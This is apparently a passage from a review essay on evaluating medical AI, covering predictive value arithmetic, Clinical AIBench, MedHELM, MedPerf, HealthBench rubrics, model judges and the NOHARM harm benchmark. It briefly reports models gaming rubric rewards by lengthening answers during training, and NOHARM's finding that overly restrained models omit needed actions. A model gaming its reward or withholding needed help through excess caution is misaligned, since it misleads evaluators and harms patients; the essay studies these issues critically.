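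Finally, developers like to include many ill people in a test set, because three cancer cases are too few to measure reliably how well a system finds cancer. This changes the natural ratio of ill to healthy people. Huang and colleagues call that change a source of spectrum bias, but it is better to treat it as a separate problem. The ratio alone does not affect sensitivity, which is measured only in ill people, or specificity, measured only in healthy ones. It does greatly affect the probability that a person with a positive result is ill.

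### What a positive result is worth

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are ill. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are ill, and a test with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. The test flags all 100 ill people. It also flags 8 percent of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 792. Only 100 of the 892 flagged people are ill, or 11 percent. In general, where prevalence is the share of people who are ill:

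positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the same test is applied to the 169 cancers and 207 harmless lesions from the skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues (totals across the study's three separate tests), it flags all the cancers and about 17 of the harmless lesions, so 91 percent of the flagged lesions are cancers.

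| Share of people who are ill | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 45% (the skin cancer tests combined) | 91% |
| 33% | 86% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% |

Odds make the pattern easier to see. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 1 / 0.08, or 12.5. Odds of 169 to 207 become about 10 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 8. For half of the flagged people to be ill at a prevalence of 1 percent, the specificity would have to be about 99 percent. For 91 percent of them to be ill, as at the higher prevalence, it would have to be 99.9 percent.

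Not every test set needs the natural ratio of ill to healthy people. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a set with 100 ill people needs 10,000 patients, and somebody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each of them. It takes much less work to measure sensitivity and specificity on a set with extra ill people and then calculate the predictive value for the clinic in question. This works as long as the ill and healthy people in the set are like those in the clinic, so spectrum bias is a harder problem than an unnatural ratio.

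### An eye clinic in Western Australia

The 12 percent that Huang and colleagues quoted from a primary care practice is a real example of this arithmetic. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a six-month trial of the team's own system at a practice with four doctors. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can end in blindness. Nurses photographed the eyes of 193 patients with diabetes, the system classified each patient as needing a referral or not, and an ophthalmologist graded the same pictures to provide the reference answers.

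The ophthalmologist found two patients who needed a referral. The system flagged both of them and 15 others. It correctly cleared 176 of the 191 patients who didn't need a referral, a specificity of 92 percent. Two of its 17 flags were correct, a predictive value of 12 percent, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for a prevalence of 1 percent.

The published margin of error is wrong, though. Kanagasingam and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 18 percent for the predictive value, and Huang and colleagues repeat it. An interval that narrow would require well over a hundred flagged patients. With 2 true cases among 17 flagged patients, the exact interval is about 1.5 to 36 percent. The sensitivity is even less certain, because a system that finds two out of two cases could, by the same method, have a true sensitivity as low as 16 percent.

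Before the trial, the team tested the system on a database in which roughly one image in three showed disease, and found a specificity of 93 percent. If the system had caught every case in that database, its positive predictive value would have been 88 percent. Specificity hardly changed in the clinic, so the difference in predictive value between the database and the clinic is nearly all due to the proportion of images showing disease, and very little of it is due to spectrum bias.

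The errors still show what a carefully selected image collection can miss. Six of the 15 false alarms were in patients with drusen, deposits in the eye that the system mistook for a sign of retinopathy. Others came from reflections off a dirty lens or uneven light at the edge of the picture. The team had trained its grading network only on pictures of adequate quality and relied on a separate filter to catch the bad ones, but the filter missed some.

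Huang and colleagues present the 12 percent predictive value as a failure of AI in practice, which seems too harsh for a screening program. The system told 176 people within minutes that they needed no referral. An ophthalmologist who checked only the flagged patients, as Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend, would have had 17 sets of pictures to read instead of 193. A low predictive value would do much more harm if each positive result led straight to an operation.

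Where more patients are ill, a less specific system can have a higher positive predictive value. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* describes a pilot in Oslo with 128 people, apparently recruited mostly from a hospital's patients, where 20.2 percent of the results showed retinopathy. The software had a sensitivity of 94.0 percent and a specificity of only 72.6 percent for any retinopathy. By the formula, about 46 percent of its positive results were correct, four times the share in Australia.

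### Clinical AIBench, the proposers' own benchmark

Two years after their proposal, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented a benchmark, Clinical AIBench, in *OpenClinicalAI*. It was meant to keep the irregularities that others clean out of their data, and its first version covers Alzheimer's disease. The paper also presented an AI system, OpenClinicalAI, designed to do well on such data. The benchmark uses 9,593 visits by 2,127 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research project that has followed volunteers at 67 sites in the United States and Canada.

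The closed setting imitates earlier research. Everyone in it either has Alzheimer's disease or is cognitively normal, and a system may use only a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and the patient's past records. The open setting differs in three ways.

- **Unfamiliar patients.** The test includes everyone with mild cognitive impairment, which is a decline short of dementia, and everyone with significant memory concern, who worry about their memory. Developers get no training data for either group. The correct answer for these people is "unknown", which means sending them to a clinician.
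- **Many kinds of examination.** There are 13 types of data: basic information from a consultation, cognitive assessments, further cognitive tests, psychiatric symptoms, everyday functioning, a physical and neurological examination, blood, urine, MRI, two kinds of positron emission tomography (PET) scan, genes, and spinal fluid.
- **Gaps.** If a patient never had an examination, the benchmark leaves the gap instead of filling it with an estimate. The gap stands for a hospital that can't do the examination.

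OpenClinicalAI starts with the patient's basic information and any earlier records. It calculates the probability of each diagnosis, including "unknown", and gives an answer if one passes a threshold (0.95 for both Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition). Otherwise it requests the examinations it predicts will help most or, failing that, a cheap routine one, and calculates again. If it runs out of examinations, it refers the patient to a clinician. To recognize unfamiliar patients, it uses OpenMax, which measures how far a case lies from the typical cases of each known category.

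For comparison, the team built a standard system from a widely used image-recognition network and a classifier, which always needs an MRI scan. The bottom row of this table is a calculation from the published rates and the number of visits in each category:

| | Standard system | OpenClinicalAI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, closed setting | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| AUC for Alzheimer's disease, open setting | 0.840 | 0.950 |
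| Sensitivity for Alzheimer's disease, open setting | 55% | 85% |
| Sensitivity for normal cognition, open setting | 33% | 81% |
| Withheld categories recognized as unknown | 89% | 94% |
| Definite diagnoses given to people from withheld categories | about 63% | about 32% |

The standard system's sensitivity of 55 percent cannot be compared directly with an AUC of 0.978, because sensitivity depends on the threshold and AUC does not. With such a strict threshold, a cautious system refers many people with Alzheimer's disease to a clinician without misdiagnosing them. The fall in AUC from 0.978 to 0.840 is therefore fairer evidence. It shows that a system can separate ill people from healthy ones almost perfectly and still have trouble when the test data include people whose condition falls between the two.

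Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in a revised version of *OpenClinicalAI*, tested six more systems from earlier research and found the same pattern, so the gap between the settings doesn't come from one badly chosen comparison. All six had lower AUCs for Alzheimer's disease in the open setting. With a simple threshold, none recognized more than 15 percent of the unfamiliar cases, and one recognized about 2 in 4,637. Adding OpenMax helped, but the systems then missed more of the familiar cases.

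OpenClinicalAI also needed fewer scans, calling for MRI in 31 percent of the open-setting visits. The closed setting gives a small example of how cleaning changes test data. Of its 716 test visits, 122 (about one in six) had no MRI scan, and the team discarded these when testing the systems that depend on one.

### The mix of patients in the open setting

The result in the bottom row of the table is much worse than the row above it suggests. OpenClinicalAI wrongly gave a definite diagnosis in only 6 percent of the unfamiliar cases, but those cases make up 4,637 of the 5,353 test visits. That amounts to 280 wrong diagnoses, compared with about 593 correct diagnoses for people with Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition. The eye clinic example has the same problem, because one category is much more common than the other.

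The test set's mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases is a by-product of how the team divided the data. They put most people with Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition in the training set and everyone with the other two conditions in the test set. Unfamiliar cases therefore make up 87 percent of the test visits but only 48 percent of the visits in the cohort. If the test set had the cohort's mix and the error rates stayed the same, about 6 percent of OpenClinicalAI's definite diagnoses would be wrong instead of 32 percent. The test set's mix also makes the headline accuracy of 92.5 percent look better than it should, because a program that answered "unknown" every time would score 87 percent.

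This is odd in a benchmark from a group that had criticized others for ignoring the natural ratio. Anyone can easily use the published sensitivities to recalculate the results for a different mix, but the benchmark has no information on what mix a memory clinic would see.

### A data split that adds up to 110 percent

Anyone reproducing the benchmark in the 2021 paper will also find that its descriptions of the data split conflict. Huang and colleagues write that 85 percent of the people with Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition went into the training set, 5 percent into the validation set (for adjusting the system during development) and 20 percent into the test set. These shares add up to 110 percent. The supplement instead describes drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each person. Those with numbers below 0.8 go into the training set, those from 0.8 to 0.85 into the validation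 set, and the rest into the test set, which gives shares of 80, 5 and 15 percent.

In the 2023 version, Huang and colleagues repeat the impossible shares, now as a description of the closed setting. The counts of people settle the matter:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 587 (79%) | 44 (6%) | 109 (15%) |
| Normal cognition | 466 (79%) | 31 (5%) | 92 (16%) |

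So the supplement is right and the main text is a slip that survived two years. It does not affect the results.

In 2021 the team wrote that all of a person's visits belong to the same set. But the three sets contain 1,025, 73 and 1,460 people, a total of 2,558, and the cohort has only 2,127, so a few hundred people must be in more than one set. According to a note in the 2023 version, when someone's diagnosis changes, the team treats the visits before and after as if they came from different people. A volunteer could therefore be in the training set as cognitively normal and in the test set, a few years later, as a person with mild cognitive impairment.

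Having the same people in training and test data usually inflates a score, because a system can recognize the person instead of the disease. Here it could just as easily lower the score, because a system that recognized the volunteer would repeat the old diagnosis. Finding out which effect is larger requires rerunning the test without those people.

### How Clinical AIBench compares with the 2019 proposal

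The strongest part of Clinical AIBench is its task design. Diagnosis proceeds in steps, different patients need different examinations, and the system is allowed to give "don't know" as an answer. These were among the main requirements in the 2019 proposal, and few medical benchmarks of the time met any of them.

The data are further from the original idea because ADNI is a research cohort. Its volunteers were 92 percent White, 81 percent had at least 14 years of education, and research staff examined them according to a protocol. An examination may be missing because of the study's schedule or because a volunteer declined a spinal tap, so the gaps only roughly imitate those caused by limited equipment at a small rural hospital. Many clinics can't collect and process data to ADNI's standards. Anyone using OpenClinicalAI would have to do so, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation.

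The unfamiliar patients aren't very unfamiliar either, since mild cognitive impairment often progresses to Alzheimer's disease and is very common in memory clinics. The four categories leave out vascular dementia, depression that looks like dementia, and Alzheimer's disease combined with another condition. Each person also has only one label per visit, the same limitation the group had objected to in the skin cancer study.

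The labels are also somewhat circular. ADNI sorts its volunteers partly by their scores on the Mini-Mental State Exam and the Clinical Dementia Rating, and OpenClinicalAI can request both scores. Access to part of the reference answer probably explains some of its advantage over a system that uses mainly a brain scan, although a doctor would use the same scores.

The 2021 paper uses another AI system as its baseline, and the 2023 version adds more AI systems. Neither includes the comparison with clinicians that the proposal had called essential. Huang and colleagues say they left it out because OpenClinicalAI's AUC in the closed setting was so close to perfect that they considered a comparison unnecessary, and because its job of handling typical patients and referring the rest is different from a clinician's. The first reason relies on the closed setting, which the same paper dismisses as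 unrealistic. The second is stronger, but a clinic would still want to know how well its doctors do on the patients the system handles.

### Private records and open suites

A research cohort like ADNI is an understandable choice because its volunteers agreed to take part in research and scientists can apply for access to the data. Ordinary hospital patients haven't agreed to this, so a hospital can't put their records on the internet. Test sets are therefore harder to publish the more closely they resemble real practice, and other researchers can't check a test set that hasn't been published.

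MedHELM includes all of these kinds of data. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports that, in the published version, 16 of the 37 benchmarks are public, seven are open to researchers who obtain approval, and 14 are private. The two benchmarks that the team added after the preprint are both public exam sets, so they made the suite more open but less clinical.

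The team keeps the 14 data sets private partly to protect patients and comply with the law, and partly so that no developer can train a model on the test cases. The second reason matters more every year because companies train language models on whatever text they can collect. Private sets also help check the public ones. If a model does well on public benchmarks and badly on comparable private ones, its training data may have included the public benchmarks' answers.

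Keeping test sets private means that outsiders have to trust the results, because they can't look for wrong reference answers or find out why a model failed. One institution also decides what gets tested, though accounts of the process differ. The MedHELM team says researchers can submit a model through the project's code repository, and the team will run the tests in its own secure environment. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper on leaderboards for language models, reports that the leaderboard takes no public submissions and that its maintainers test a selection of models from major laboratories.

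Anyone can rerun an open suite such as *Medmarks* (2026) and look at the individual questions. This openness is also a weakness, because developers could train their models on those questions.

The MedHELM paper suggests making artificial versions of the private data sets. These could help other researchers test their software and reproduce the general pattern of results. But it also argues that artificial data probably can't reproduce the ambiguities, inconsistencies and shorthand of real records, which were the reason for using real records in the first place.

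### Sending the model to the data

A more promising approach leaves the records where they are. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform that sends the AI system to the hospitals. MLCommons, the industry and research consortium that runs the platform, also runs well-known speed tests for AI hardware. Contributors came from more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals.

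The team starts from hospitals' reasons for not sharing data. A hospital that shares records risks their theft or misuse, trouble with privacy law, and a loss of public trust. It also has to pay for removing names, converting formats, and legal review, and a data transfer agreement often takes several months or more. If the resulting AI product succeeds, most of the profit will probably go to its developer, so the hospital has little to gain and it is sensible to refuse.

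A MedPerf benchmark works as follows:

1. A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' groups, defines the clinical task, the kinds of patients to include, how to label them, and the metrics.
2. The committee supplies three software packages. One prepares and checks a hospital's data, one holds an example model, and one calculates the scores.
3. Each hospital runs the first package on its own records, labels the cases, and registers the data set. The central server learns that the data exist and, if the hospital agrees, receives summary statistics.
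4. Developers put their trained models into packages of the same form, and the committee approves them.
5. The hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The scoring package compares the model's output with the hospital's labels.
6. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. The server combines the scores from all the hospitals.

MLCommons calls this federated evaluation, to distinguish it from federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train a model without pooling their records. Federated learning is riskier because hospitals repeatedly send out updates to the model, which can reveal information about patients. The scores from an evaluation contain far less information, and the hospital doesn't need a network connection while the test is running.

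The largest demonstration so far is the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, in which software outlined brain tumors on scans. MedPerf ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models generally did well but performed poorly in some cases because the data differed. Validation at a single hospital would be unlikely to show this. Karargyris and colleagues also ran smaller pilots on brain tumors, the pancreas and surgical videos. The first two used public data sets in place of hospitals, so they tested the software but not cooperation with real hospitals.

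Test data can be unrealistic even when they stay at the hospitals. The committee still decides which patients to include, and the preparation package has to convert every hospital's records to one format. A committee that requires a complete set of scans will lose the same patients as a developer who deletes incomplete records. Participating hospitals also need staff who can install software and label cases, which favors large teaching hospitals. Because each hospital labels its own cases, a low score at one site could come from the model failing there or from local experts drawing tumors differently. The organizers can't easily find out which, because they don't see the scans.

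Early users' complaints included thin documentation and error messages that made faults hard to trace. MLCommons has since added a web interface. IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Alberta have taken part in newer work on the platform. The platform may also appeal to developers who are reluctant to hand over their code.

That reluctance is a serious limit for language models. Developers can send a hospital a packaged tumor-outlining program, but the companies behind the leading language models offer them only as an online service. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can accommodate such models if the package passes the hospital's data to a service that guarantees compliance with privacy law. The hospital then still sends patient records to another organization's computers, although under contract and without publishing them.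 Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem for hospitals that have the hardware to run them.

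## Scoring answers, harm and patient benefit

Huang and colleagues wanted a suite's main metric to reflect patient benefit, such as overall survival. The large suites for language models instead use ratings of answer quality from experts, or from a model that stands in for them. They do so mostly because a fixed set of patient records seldom contains enough information to calculate a benefit.

### Why patient records seldom show benefit

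A treatment's benefit is the difference it makes to a patient's outcome, but a record shows only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose. Scoring a system only on patients for whom it agrees with the doctor can make terrible advice look good, even though the outcome of the system's choice is on record for those patients.

Suppose doctors at a hospital saw 1,000 people with pneumonia. They admitted 400, of whom 40 died, and sent 600 home, of whom 6 died. A program that sends everyone home agrees with the doctors on the 600 patients they sent home, 1 percent of whom died, while a program that admits everyone agrees with them on the 400 they admitted, 10 percent of whom died. If we compare the programs by these death rates, sending everyone home looks ten times safer, but only because the doctors admitted the sickest patients.

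Data from a randomized trial avoid this problem because patients were assigned to treatments at random, but trials cover only a small share of the decisions doctors make. Adjusting statistically for how ill the patients were can also help, if the records contain everything that influenced the doctor, including how breathless a patient looked. Most benchmark makers have neither option, so they ask experts what a good answer would contain.

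### Exact match, F1 and win rates

The simplest metric is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference answer. In one MedHELM example, the task is to give a patient's score on HAS-BLED, a scale of bleeding risk, and the reference answer is 4. A model that answers 3 gets no points, just like a model that answers 0. Exact match is cheap to run, easy to reproduce, and suits calculations and multiple-choice questions, but it scores all errors the same regardless of how they would affect a patient.

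For lists such as billing codes, MedHELM uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's codes that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found. If a record has ten correct codes and the model lists eight codes, six of them correct, precision is 75 percent and recall is 60 percent. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67 percent.

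MedHELM's win rate counts head-to-head wins regardless of margin. DeepSeek R1 led the preprint's ranking by win rate, but o3-mini had the higher average score, 0.77 against 0.75. A hospital that wants to avoid very bad results might prefer the average, though neither figure shows whether the leading model's errors are tolerable.

None of these metrics works well for free text, since two good discharge summaries can share few phrases. Older software measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, but "stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" overlap almost completely. Benchmark makers have therefore turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that are each worth points.

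### How HealthBench works

The best-known rubric benchmark in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations about health. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, reports that 262 clinicians across 60 countries created the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese rubric benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. It also notes that language models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians contributed more to the scoring than to the cases.

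The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation. A model judge, GPT-4.1, then decides for each criterion separately whether the reply meets it. Criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things a reply should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) restates the official formula:

score for a conversation = points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

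Imagine that a parent asks about a baby with a high fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help at once | +7 | Yes |
| Asks how old the baby is | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 15, or 27 percent. The −6 does not count toward the maximum, so a perfect reply gets 100 percent. A bad reply can score below zero. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations, each weighted equally regardless of how many criteria it has. If that average falls outside the range 0 to 1, the formula sets it to the nearest limit.

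Good advice in a reply can offset dangerous advice in its score. In the example, a reply that met all four criteria would score 9/15, or 60 percent, despite recommending aspirin. A reply that only told the parent to get help would be much better for the baby but would score 7/15, or 47 percent. The Chinese benchmark partly avoids this problem by giving every case 30 criteria and requiring answers to meet a coverage threshold.

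A rubric also detects only errors that its writers anticipated. If a reply invents a drug interaction and no criterion mentions invented facts, the reply loses no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examines this problem by planting false statements in answers and grading the original and altered versions separately. The results depended on which of three models did the grading.

### Long and cautious answers

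The MedHELM team argues that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers, which suit a chatbot that advises patients on its own but not an assistant for a busy clinician. The concern makes sense because a reply that covers more points has more chances to meet a criterion.

There is good evidence that longer answers score higher on rubrics of this type. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models on 406 clinical scenarios, with requests for concise, default or detailed answers. The median answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and both models' scores rose with length. Some of the extra points were probably deserved, since a request for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

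The incentive also shows up when developers train a model to raise its rubric scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. In the paper's more detailed analysis, longer answers met more of the criteria for including something but did no better on the criteria for leaving something out. They also contained more claims, each of which could be wrong.

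*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) defends the judges. For any one question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But a model that wrote 234 characters on average outscored one that wrote 538, so the judges seem to have given points for meeting criteria rather than for length. This defense of the judges is fair, but it doesn't justify the rubrics. If a rubric lists more points than a worried patient can take in, an answer isn't better for meeting all of them. The answers in this experiment were also far shorter than typical HealthBench replies.

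Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Training with the rewards in *Health-SCORE* (2026) shortened the average answer from 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364, and training with rubrics written by people shortened it to 425.

OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional deducts points for long answers. According to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system built from several models, the deduction is 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3,000-character answer therefore loses about 3 points out of 100.

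The adjustment can change which model ranks first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a steeper version to HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of questions. Before the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Afterwards it scored 25 points, compared with 41 and 32 for the other two.

The MDIA developers object that short answers leave out things doctors need, such as doses and warning signs. In their 525 samples, answers under 2,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.47, and answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. But this correlation is what raised the suspicion, so it can't show that the longer answers were better for anyone. A more convincing objection is that one reference length can't suit every question. The evidence-traceable benchmark sets a separate reference length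 for each level of task, which seems more sensible.

Adjusting scores for length does not correct for excessive caution. A one-line answer that sends every patient to the emergency department would lose no points for length, and it would lose points under a rubric only if a physician had included a criterion against unnecessary referrals.

### Can a model judge replace a clinician?

HealthBench and MedHELM use model judges because clinicians don't have time to read tens of thousands of answers. In MedHELM, a jury of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. All three jurors (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were also among the nine models tested, so they graded their own answers as well as the other models'.

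To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated a sample of answers on the same scales. The sample had 31 cases from a set of notes on patient visits and 25 from a set of medical questions. The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. They calculated the same figure for two automatic measures of text similarity:

| Agreement | Both sets (56 cases) | Visit notes (31) | Medical questions (25) |
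|---|---|---|---|
| Jury with clinicians | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) with clinicians | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) with clinicians | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

These results are far too weak to support the team's conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The 95 percent interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and the one for the clinicians' 0.43 runs from 0.30 to 0.59. On the visit notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with each other. A crude similarity measure also did better than the jury on each of the two sets, though not the same measure each time. With so few cases, most of these differences could be due to chance.

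The comparison also favors the jury. Its ratings were compared with the average rating of several clinicians, which is steadier than one person's opinion, while the clinicians' figure comes from comparing individuals. The team also rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness before calculating agreement, so a jury that gave every answer one point too many would get the same agreement score. The check therefore supports, at most, using the jury to rank answers, and doesn't validate MedHELM's absolute scores for note-writing.

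Model judges do better when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models checked whether summaries contained particular facts. Its agreement with the majority of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A single physician's kappa was 0.67, though the difference was uncertain and nearly disappeared when another model wrote the summaries. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model judge sorted answers to questions about surgery into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.85. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria are closer to these tasks than MedHELM's five-point scales.

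*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), from a German hospital, provides the most critical evidence. It tested six models with downloadable weights as judges on four sets of clinical texts that experts had already rated. Replacing the experts with model judges changed 57.2 percent of the category ratings and 41.7 percent of the winners in comparisons between two texts. The judges caught between 13 and 90 percent of clinical errors. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries changed the judges' votes in 17 to 34 percent of pairs, and these changes favored text written by a model over text written by a person.

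The results were better for summaries of nursing records, which most judges rated about as well as human raters did. Agreement was high on how organized or comprehensible these summaries were. Because of European privacy law, the audit used only models that a hospital can run itself, and the strongest commercial models might do better. Still, success in one task or language did not carry over to the next, which is a good reason to check a judge separately for each.

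### When clinicians disagree

A judge can only be as good as the verdicts used to check it. HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion, with two physicians judging most cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases.

Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.36 between two physicians. HealthBench's own check avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on this measure, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the topic.

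Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. They attribute the other 81.8 percent to case-specific noise. This overstates the noise, because their calculation has no separate term for differences in the quality of the replies. Based on the disagreement rate, around 60 percent is more plausible.

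The most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 28.0 percent of those cases, compared with 13.4 percent when the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty. Benchmark makers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding details such as a patient's age or medication. The reduction may be small, since these categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation. A benchmark that supplies every detail also no longer tests whether a model notices missing information.

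The same problem affects any reference answer that depends on judgment. If one physician's verdict counts as correct, a second competent physician will be marked wrong in more than a fifth of these cases, and so will a model that shares the second physician's view. Biopsy diagnoses also depend on judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3 percent of the time, and 48 percent for borderline abnormalities.

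The MedHELM comparison is also less impressive because clinicians hardly agree with each other, which makes their level of agreement easy to match. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the jury's slight lead reflects consistency rather than better judgment. Benchmark makers could collect more verdicts per case and report scores separately for the cases on which physicians agree, where a low score could clearly be attributed to the model.

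### Weighting errors by severity

Some benchmarks come closer to the 2019 demand by scoring the harm an answer might do. One is the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark, which Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*. It has 17 safety metrics and 13 effectiveness metrics, weighted from 1 to 5. Ignoring a severe allergy has a weight of 5, miscalculating a dose 4, and a poor follow-up plan 2. The test consists of 2,069 invented scenarios covering 26 hospital departments. Thirty-two specialists revised the scenarios and wrote scoring standards for them.

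Six models averaged 57.2 percent overall, with 54.7 for safety and 62.3 for effectiveness, and they did 13.3 percent worse in high-risk scenarios. MedGPT, a medical model, ranked first and scored 91.2 percent for safety, almost 20 points ahead of the next model. MedGPT's maker, Medlinker, employs the paper's first author, and the model judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models tested. A neutral group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking, although neither fact proves it wrong.

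The preprint *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that look like a technical fault: 0.10 for diagnosing common diseases, 0.01 for lethal drug interactions and 0.00 for high-risk medication in children. In MedHELM, the same version of the model had a win rate of 64 percent, level with o3-mini and just behind the leader. A model that bad at common diagnoses could hardly have done so well there, so cut-off replies or a formatting problem seem more likely. The low scores also pull down the averages across all six models.

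The paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. According to the text, 13 of the 30 metrics are yes-or-no judgments and the rest allow partial credit, but the table of metrics lists 18 as yes-or-no. Weighting errors by their consequences is still a clear improvement on simply counting them.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

The most careful attempt to score harm so far is NOHARM, from a team led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The team chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 16,399 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists about real patients. Doctors edited the details in many of the cases to protect patients' identities or to add information a specialist would have looked up in the chart.

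For every case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Eight language models suggested both good and bad actions, and 4,249 remained after duplicates were merged. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, according to whether its benefit outweighs its harm and how severe the harm could be. Actions at the top of the scale would harm the patient if the doctor left them out, those at the bottom would themselves do harm, and those in between are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed, and otherwise drops to a lower level.

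The scale therefore covers both errors of commission, such as prescribing opioids for a simple urinary infection, and errors of omission, such as failing to recommend an antibiotic for it. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5 percent of the actions, much closer agreement than for HealthBench's criteria. But that figure excludes the uncertain actions, where disagreement is most likely.

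In the first version, the team tested 31 models and two artificial ones, of which one recommended random actions and the other only ever reassured the patient:

| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 12–15 | 9% for the best |
| Worst models | 40 | 22% for the worst |
| Reassurance only | 29 | 29% |

The program that did nothing made severe errors in a larger share of cases than any model did. The two worst models made more severe errors than it did, about 40, but in fewer patients. Wu and colleagues write that doing nothing produced more harm than every model, which is true of the share of cases but not of the number of errors.

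Omissions made up 76.6 percent of the models' severe errors. The list of actions partly explains this, because omissions also made up 63.9 percent of severe errors for the program that picked actions at random. The excess is still large enough to matter, because developers usually test a model's safety by checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, and a model that says little counts as safe on such a test.

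NOHARM suggests that caution of this kind can hurt patients. It measured restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of uncertain value, and found that safety was highest when restraint was moderate. Prompting GPT-5, which was very restrained, to recommend more raised its safety score. The same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot. So a good harm metric penalizes both models that order every test and models that order too few. A rubric that mostly lists things to mention can't do both.

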